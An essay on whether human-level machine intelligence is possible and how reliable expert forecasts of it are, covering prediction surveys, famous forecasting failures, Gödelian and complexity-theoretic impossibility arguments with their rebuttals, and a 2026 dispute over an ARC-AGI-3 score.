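The relevant field depends on which sense of "possible" is in dispute. Philosophers of mind ask whether anything other than a living brain could think, and neuroscientists know what brains do that a machine might have to reproduce. Their knowledge helps in judging whether machine intelligence is possible in principle, but it is of little use in predicting what a company can build by 2035. Machine-learning researchers know best what current methods can do and where they fail, so they can best judge whether known methods will suffice. Predicting a date also requires knowledge of money, chips and electricity, which economists study, and skill in turning incomplete evidence into a probability. Professional forecasters practise that skill and get the feedback that AI researchers lack, though only on questions that are settled within a few years.

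Few people know more than two of these fields well, and being eminent in one does not make someone reliable about the others. Armstrong and Sotala expect chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however good they are at their own work.

Even the right specialist may face a question she can't answer from her expertise. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish forecasts in which AI comes from grind, meaning hard work and money, from forecasts in which it needs insight, meaning new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, take a lot of creative work and often come out late, but their announced dates are seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like that, even though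 they know exactly what they are trying to prove.

LeCun and the developers of large language models disagree, roughly, about whether machine intelligence needs only more work and resources, or new insights as well. Anyone who predicts its arrival date by extrapolating computing power has assumed that no new insights are needed. Armstrong and Sotala found many forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain in operations per second. Most included no argument that speed was the only thing missing.

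### How much of the dispute is technical?

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, doubt that technical knowledge is what divides the two sides. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the dispute over whether AI will transform society. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science cannot settle:

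1. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could anyone recognise it?
2. Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue at its present pace or stall?

A good example is the disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, which continues to accelerate, while Modis sees S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The two shapes look almost the same in the early part of an S-curve, so the data up to now cannot show who is right. Each man relies on a belief about how history works, and expertise in machine learning would not help either of them justify it.

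Fisher and Severini are persuasive about claims as sweeping as Kurzweil's. He traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and calls the coming merger of human and machine intelligence our destiny, which no experiment on a neural network could support. Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in the inevitability of machine intelligence reinforces itself, since companies and governments that hold it will race to build the technology first.

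These arguments are less persuasive about the narrower question of feasibility. The surveys define HLMI and FAOL by what machines can do, so a philosopher who denies that a machine could ever really think might still agree that it had reached either milestone. The pace of progress can also be partly measured. Fisher and Severini themselves cite economists who found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which is evidence against the view that progress speeds itself up. The shape of a growth curve eventually becomes clear, too. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but adoption in the United States has since reached about 92%.

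They concede in their introduction that many disputes about AI are highly technical, including whether resources will run out and whether current methods will keep improving with scale, and that laypeople have good reason to defer to experts on these. LeCun's disagreement with the companies is largely technical in this way. He says that systems trained on text will fail to predict the consequences of physical actions and that world models will succeed. Researchers can build both, give them the same tests and compare the scores. A result would remove one reason for disagreeing about when machine intelligence will arrive, though it would not settle the question.

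Fisher and Severini want to bring philosophers of history, epistemologists and political theorists into the debate. These scholars would notice assumptions that engineers overlook. But they would get no more feedback on long-range forecasts than engineers do, so we have no reason to expect more accurate dates from them.

### The famous failures

Popular arguments about expert prediction usually rely on a few stories. The favourite is about Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time. On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked how the pilot of an aeroplane could ever stop, since only speed kept him up and "Once he stops he falls a dead mass" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024).

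Newcomb had given his main argument two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb, 1901). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine able to carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

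The arithmetic is correct. But lift also increases with the square of speed, so a machine that flies about 40% faster can carry twice the load on each square metre of wing. Builders also don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. The Wrights stretched fabric over light wooden frames and braced them with wire. As for stopping, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already landed safely from many glides in the 1890s. Newcomb reasoned from general principles about a craft in which others were getting quick, clear feedback.

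But that feedback did not make the Wrights good at predicting dates. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. He knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, yet he and his brother flew two years later.

Newcomb's claim was also weaker than the legend suggests. In his strongest statement, quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he denied only that "known substances", known machines and known forces could produce a practical flying machine. According to Today in Science History, in the October 1903 article he thought it quite likely that people would fly from continent to continent in the twentieth century, using natural forces still to be discovered. He was wrong about what known methods could do, but he never called flight impossible in principle.

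Ernest Rutherford's case is harder to explain away, because he was the leading authority in his field. On 11 September 1933 he reviewed 25 years of work on splitting atoms and warned people who hoped to get power from it that their expectations were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in a London newspaper. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction to the next day, 12 September, and the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

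In one version of the remark, Rutherford spoke only of the means and knowledge then available. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) includes no such condition and says that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. If Rutherford did include the condition, he was arguably right, because Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and nobody discovered the fission of uranium until the end of 1938. Rutherford knew which tool might supply the missing insight, since the *Nature* report of his talk calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", but that did not help him foresee the result.

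Rutherford had once been on the other side of such a disagreement. In 1907 Lord Kelvin, then a revered senior figure in British physics, doubted the evidence that radioactive atoms change into other elements. When a colleague suggested that he read the evidence, Kelvin replied that he had read Rutherford's book and was still unconvinced.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned cases like these into a rule, now known as Clarke's first law. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible.

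Two founders of AI made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Clarke's law doesn't cover their mistake, because it concerns whether something is possible, and they were wrong about when it would happen.

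The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no standing in computer science, did better in some ways. He argued in 1965 that human skill depends on intuition and bodily experience that nobody can write down as rules, and that AI researchers had mistaken some early successes for the first steps towards intelligence. Over the following decades, most of them gave up writing rules by hand for tasks such as vision and translation. But neural networks learn from examples, so Dreyfus's being right about handwritten rules doesn't automatically count against today's systems. He also underrated chess programs. In 1967 he lost to one, after writing that none could play even amateur chess.

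Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) included Dreyfus among five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. Five famous cases can illustrate overconfidence but can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember striking predictions. Suppose eminent scientists have called 100 inventions impossible and ten of them were later built. An anthology of foolish predictions would include only those ten, and its readers could conclude that scientists who say "impossible" are always wrong, even though they were right 90% of the time.

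The bias is stronger because a single memorable event, such as the flight of a working aeroplane, can refute a claim of impossibility, whereas repeated failures to build a perpetual-motion machine never finally prove the sceptics right. Newcomb's own article contains some correct verdicts of impossibility that are rarely quoted. One concerns making rain by setting off explosives in the sky, which scientists had called absurd. Enthusiasts ridiculed them for it, and Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to try. Newcomb also objected in advance to Clarke's way of reasoning, writing that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference.

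People who expect machine intelligence can cite Newcomb's and Rutherford's mistaken doubts about other technologies, while skeptics can cite Simon's and Minsky's overoptimistic forecasts about AI. Measuring how reliable experts are requires collecting predictions without regard to how they turned out.

### Collecting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala compared experts' predictions about AI with those of non-experts. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers had compiled by searching the literature, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates were often fifty years apart, so many had to be badly wrong whatever happened. The study attributed 62 of the predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and 34% of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the others. Fifteen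 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would mean that knowing AI did not make them more reliable.

That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight entries (Grace, 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). That entry seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the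 correction.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them. AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by AGI researchers (people who work on building general intelligence), 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. Half of the predictions in this last group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But AGI researchers' predictions were closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. Perhaps AGI researchers know something that their colleagues don't, but it is at least as likely that people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it.

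Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compared experts with laypeople in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He surveyed 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news website The Conversation. He asked them by what year the chance of HLMI, under Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

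| Group in Walsh's survey | Median year for a 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' date for a 50% chance was more than twenty years later than the readers', and their date for a 90% chance was about fifty years later. So knowing AI did go with a more cautious opinion. But the readers were not a random sample of the public, because they had just read an article about a program that beat top poker players and had chosen to follow its link to the survey.

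The gap does not show which group was closer to the truth. Walsh took it as a sign that the public expected too much. AI researchers in later surveys have given earlier dates than his experts did, so the readers look less naive now than they did in 2017.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2016 ESPAI also asked researchers about 32 smaller milestones, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. The median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but language models could do it by 2023. The median forecast for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. This was the company's own result on a past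 exam, but even allowing generously for that, the forecast was about two decades too late.

By contrast, researchers were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. That year a team at Berkeley set a record with a robot that took nearly two minutes to fold each garment. In these examples, researchers underestimated progress on written work and overestimated it on physical work.

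More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI's progress on written work. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in its repeated forecasting survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), seemed to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, the median expert had forecast a best score of 14%, and systems reached 33%. By Shanteau's list, experts have a reasonable chance of forecasting benchmarks well, so this miss is more worrying than a wrong date for machine intelligence would be. However, a single unexpected advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten such misses may reflect only one or two independent mistakes.

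The leaders of AI companies have tended to make the opposite error. In 2020 Musk forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. By 2025 AI could beat most people at many tests, but no system could do everything an ordinary person can. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, programmers at most companies were still writing most of their own code. Amodei replied that October that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, which is a much narrower claim than his original one.

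Company leaders know as much about AI as the researchers in the surveys, and they see new models earlier, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their errors. They also choose which forecasts to make and know that investors are listening, whereas survey researchers choose the questions and usually publish only the combined answers. In 2015, AI Impacts tried to estimate how much such differences matter. It guessed that forecasts people volunteer in public run less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that groups made up of optimists, such as AGI researchers, give dates about two decades too early. Correcting for that optimism would mean adding about twenty years to an AGI researcher's date. Benchmark results since then are a reason to add less, but nobody has worked out how much less.

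## Could a proof or a working system settle the question instead?

A sound proof that machine intelligence is impossible, or a machine that everyone accepted as intelligent, would settle the question without anyone having to choose between experts. Mathematicians have ended long disputes with proofs of impossibility. For over two thousand years people tried to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop reading their solutions, so anyone who gave up then was relying on the Academy's authority. In 1882 the German mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists, so people no longer had to rely on the Academy's judgment.

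Lindemann could prove that squaring the circle is impossible because the rules of the problem fix both the permitted tools and the required result. A working example also requires people to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Once people had watched the Wrights' aeroplane in the air, nobody argued about whether it was really flying. Machine intelligence has neither fixed tools nor an agreed result, which causes most of the problems with the arguments below.

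### The Gödelian argument

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem published by Kurt Gödel in 1931 shows that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer program that prints out theorems is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence about numbers that is true if and only if the system cannot prove it. The system would contradict itself if it proved this sentence, so a consistent system cannot prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

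Lucas's argument, which *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out together with Penrose's version, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a human mind is equivalent to some machine M.
2. Then there is a Gödel sentence, G(M), which is true but which M cannot prove.
3. A human being can recognise that G(M) is true.
4. So the human can do something that M cannot, and her mind is not equivalent to M.
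5. M could have been any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The usual reply, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in *Minds and Machines* (1960), is that a person may not be able to recognise that G(M) is true. She can prove that G(M) is true if M is consistent, but M can prove that too. To show that G(M) is true without the "if", she has to establish that M is consistent. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is equivalent to M, she therefore cannot prove that M is consistent, and Lucas cannot assume that she can without assuming what he set out to show.

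Mathematicians are confident that elementary arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence. But M would have to include everything a person could accept by mathematical reasoning, and nobody could read through such a program and see that it contained no contradiction. Even experts make mistakes about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms he considered secure, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction.

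Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system will prove anything, whereas a person who notices that she has contradicted herself withdraws something. That is true, but programmers can also write a program that makes mistakes and corrects them. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had made this point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

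Penrose tried to get round the reply in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He imagines a mathematician who supposes that she is a particular formal system, F. She trusts her own reasoning, so she also trusts everything that follows from F together with the statement "I am F". This gives a larger system with its own Gödel sentence, which she accepts because she trusts the larger system. But the larger system cannot prove that sentence, although it was supposed to contain everything she would accept while supposing that she is F. Penrose concludes that she is not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound. He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines, so she should give it up.

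*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses ideas similar to those behind Gödel's theorem to show that an AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot match human reasoning on every problem. The human has an advantage because she can use her trust in the system as a premise, and the system cannot. The result does not apply to an AI that sometimes errs, as people do. The paper also explicitly disclaims Lucas and Penrose's conclusion that human reasoning differs from that of any AI system.

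Even if the Gödelian argument worked, it would be an odd reason to expect that machines will never reach HLMI, because no one's job requires proving the Gödel sentence of the machine that might replace them. Penrose would say that the mathematician's insight is an example of the understanding people use in all their work. But that is a further claim about the mind, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

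### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith start from the brain and its surroundings instead of from logic. In the reconstruction by Rapaport, their central argument comes to this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
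3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems in that way.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system is "non-ergodic", which means that averaging over space and time loses information about it, and "non-Markovian", which means that its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. In snakes and ladders, the next position depends only on the present one and the dice, but a remark in a conversation may make sense only because of something one of the speakers said last year. Landgrebe and Smith say that no statistical model will fit data from such a system, and that an approximate one won't help because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

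Rapaport applies his distinction between practical and logical impossibility to the claim about modelling. He calls the claim that no method known today can model complex systems the Epistemic Cannot, and the claim that there could be no such method the Logical Cannot. Landgrebe and Smith need the Logical Cannot, and they say that is the claim they are making. They compare their result to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one does. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. Their evidence is a long review of existing methods and AI projects, which can only support the Epistemic Cannot.

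Landgrebe and Smith grant that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that the discovery needed here would be a revolution "ruled out as impossible by leaders in the field", citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and compares it to what a physicist might have said before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus. The objection is serious because readers were supposed to be able to rely on a proof without trusting eminent people, and here the crucial premise depends on two of them. The authorities also disagree with one another. Landgrebe and Smith take much of their account of complex systems from a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, who reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as algorithmic.

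Rapaport also doubts that a machine would need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but no human driver has that, and most people would settle for fewer serious accidents. People manage daily life with very incomplete models of the world, though they sometimes miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency. Their intelligence also varies, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. This weakens the point about exponential deviation, because a simulated brain that drifted from what one particular person would have done might still do something an intelligent person could do, just as a weather simulation that gets next month wrong still produces plausible weather.

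Emulation may also not be the only way to build an intelligent machine. Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines and computers among the things that nobody can analyse completely, yet engineers build both. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

That leaves a claim about known methods, which Rapaport is happy to discuss because he doubts that neural networks will produce machine intelligence by themselves. This claim can be tested against evidence, and some of the evidence has gone against it. In a book published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Today's models still fail in some conversations, so the sentence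 may be true if "any" is read strictly, but few readers in 2022 would have thought it consistent with what the models can do now.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Landgrebe and Smith offer no formal proof, but *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) does. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine with a human mind is possible in principle. It argues that no one could produce such a machine by training it on data within a realistic time.

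Their proof uses the theory of computational complexity, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take roughly 40,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

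Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation s with something that a human might do in it. From these she must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, which satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that humans might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and humans might show 10 of them, a program that picks at random will be right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat this rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. She needs just a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Her data contain no errors, she may use any present or future learning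 method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning.

They prove it intractable by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Perfect-vs-Chance also starts with samples, each of which pairs a string of n zeros and ones with a single digit. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts the digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The proof then goes as follows:

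1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning tractably.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours.
3. Test the program that it produces on fresh samples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such learning method exists.

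Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. Like most results of its kind, it depends on a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, however impressive it looks. Breaking the task into parts would not help, they say, because if someone could efficiently learn each human capacity and efficiently combine them, they could efficiently do the whole task.

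Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails where the learning method receives the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The method only has to learn from human behaviour, and those samples may be unrelated to it. They could come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method could fail completely on them and still learn how people behave. The proof works only if the method must learn from every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, and the appendix to the original paper does require it to succeed regardless of the distribution. That task is much harder than Dr. Ingenia's, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable.

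The objection also undermines the claim that real engineers must find the task even harder than Dr. Ingenia does. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on anything.

Guerzhoy supports this with a simpler argument. Nothing in the mathematics refers to humans, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The proof would then show that no machine can tractably learn to label them, but neural networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. One could also substitute telling dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial. Something must therefore be wrong with the proof or with how it represents the question.

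Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure. Guerzhoy anticipates this and answers that the procedure becomes easier to learn if the data include what people write down along the way. Without those notes, some cases do become unlearnable, such as predicting a message that someone has encrypted with a secret key. But another human could not predict that either, so failing at it hardly counts against a machine. He also points out that real learning methods do not search blindly. A convolutional network has assumptions about images built into its structure, which is why it learns so well from photographs. Perhaps no structure suits human behaviour equally well, but nobody has proved that.

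Guerzhoy has the stronger argument. He shows that the theorem concerns a different problem from learning a human-like mind, though he neither shows nor claims that learning such a mind is tractable. Someone might still repair the theorem by defining human behaviour precisely and proving that its particular structure makes it hard to learn.

A repaired theorem would still leave open whether HLMI is feasible, because the theorem is about whether a machine can behave like a human. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a human might do. A chess program that plays far better than any human, with moves no human would consider, fails by that standard. HLMI depends only on results, so a machine could reach it while behaving nothing like a human.

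These arguments also don't reinforce one another, because one assumes what the other two deny. Van Rooij and colleagues guarantee Dr. Ingenia that a program exists that can do what a human mind does, and they give her a distribution of human behaviour to sample from. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no such program exists, while Landgrebe and Smith say that language has no distribution from which anyone could draw adequate training data. A reader who finds all three arguments persuasive still has to decide which of these assumptions to accept.

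### Turing's replies and Chalmers's premises

People who think machine intelligence is possible have more often answered objections than offered proofs. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is the model for this approach. It proposes a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It then replies to nine objections, including the mathematical one, based on Gödel's theorem, that Lucas would develop eleven years later. Turing answered that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limitations the theorem places on machines.

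Some of his other replies still bear on the arguments above:

- Consciousness: the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions that it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can be sure that other people think, and that we normally give them the benefit of the doubt.
- Originality: Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, and that a machine which learned might go well beyond its instructions.
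- Informality: no rulebook tells people what to do in every situation, so some argue that people cannot be machines. Turing distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws of nature that describe their behaviour. The lack of a rulebook doesn't show that there are no such laws.
- Continuity: the nervous system varies smoothly and a digital computer moves in steps, so the computer cannot copy it exactly. Turing replied that the interrogator would be unable to take advantage of the difference.

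The last of these is close to Rapaport's answer to Landgrebe and Smith, since Turing and Rapaport both deny that success requires an exact copy. But good replies to nine objections are not a proof, and Turing acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" to support his views.

Sixty years later, Chalmers gave a positive argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of human level or greater, and argues from three premises:

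1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. He uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's low-level processes close enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.

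The premise that the brain is a machine has wide support among scientists, who know of no part of the brain that breaks the laws of physics. Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it relies on physics that no computer can simulate. Someone might still build a device that used the same physics, and that device would be a machine, though not a computer in the ordinary sense. Landgrebe and Smith deny the premise about emulation. They have more to prove than Chalmers, because they must rule out every route to machine intelligence and he needs only one that works.

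If Chalmers's argument is sound, machine intelligence is more than possible in principle, but the argument leaves most practical questions unanswered, including cost. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that emulating a brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if it is enough to simulate neurons as units that send signals to one another, about 10²² if the electrical behaviour inside each neuron matters, and about 10⁴³ if individual molecules matter. If individual molecules matter, an emulation might always be too expensive to count as HLMI under the AI Impacts definition.

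The argument also doesn't support the methods that companies now use. Someone could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, and their success would not show that a language model can achieve intelligence too. LeCun could accept every premise and still doubt that language models will succeed.

Chalmers explains that "before long" means within centuries. His personal opinion was that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within the following three decades, but that it was more likely than not by 2100. A reader who adopts those dates is relying on Chalmers's judgement, not his argument.

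### Has somebody already built it?

If machine intelligence already existed, these arguments would matter only as history. But people have long announced thinking machines. Van Rooij and colleagues recall that in 1957 Herbert Simon said of early AI programs that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

The claim returned in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them, and the best AI score when the Foundation released the test in March was about 0.5%. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that shows the model each environment, records what has happened and passes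 on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory of the task.

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Which score matters depends on the question. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model should use 62.7%, because the conditions are equal. But 99.9% is a reasonable score to look at when asking whether any machine can do these puzzles, because a machine includes its software, and we still credit a person who takes notes while solving a puzzle.

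Neither score shows that Astra is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that, despite the name of its test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, denied that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026), a September article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Musk and LeCun had the same kind of dispute in November.

More test results would not end this argument, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about what the scores show. Van Rooij and colleagues note that some people use "AGI" to mean a system that performs tasks across all domains, while others use it to mean a system with human-level cognition. François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test, has said that we will have AGI when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The table applies his standard and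 some of the earlier definitions to Astra's result.

| Standard | What it requires | What a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Little, since nobody is paid to solve these puzzles |
| AI Impacts (HLMI) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Not enough while machines remain worse at any task |
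| Müller and Bostrom (HLMI) | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | Little without tests of professional work |
| Chollet | No task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | One fewer such set of tasks, but someone may devise another |

Agreeing on a test in advance does not always help either. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at least a 30% chance of failing to identify the machine after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a five-minute version in which interrogators took GPT-4.5, playing a human character, for the human 73% of the time, well above Turing's threshold. Hardly any doubters of machine intelligence changed their minds, and many decided that the test had been too easy.

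They may have been right, because a person can discover that a test was poor only when something unimpressive passes it. But a sceptic who raises the standard every time can never be shown to be wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to doing this when they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. A working system can settle the question only for people who have said what they would accept and then keep to it.

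### Who checks the proof?

Most people who need a view about machine intelligence cannot check a proof in complexity theory. One reader recommended the paper by van Rooij and colleagues in *AI and ML*, a message to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list for scholars who use computers in the humanities. The reader admitted to not feeling particularly comfortable with complexity theory, and added, "I am unable to find a fault in that proof". This is weak evidence that the proof is sound, because someone without the relevant training would probably find no fault in a bad proof either.

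Proof-checking programs such as Lean can verify that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. But Guerzhoy's main objection is that a symbol which stands for human behaviour in the introduction stands for something much broader in the proof, and no proof checker can determine whether a mathematical definition captures what people mean by human behaviour. Similarly, a proof checker could confirm that Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows from their premises, but it could not establish whether mathematicians will find a way to model complex systems.

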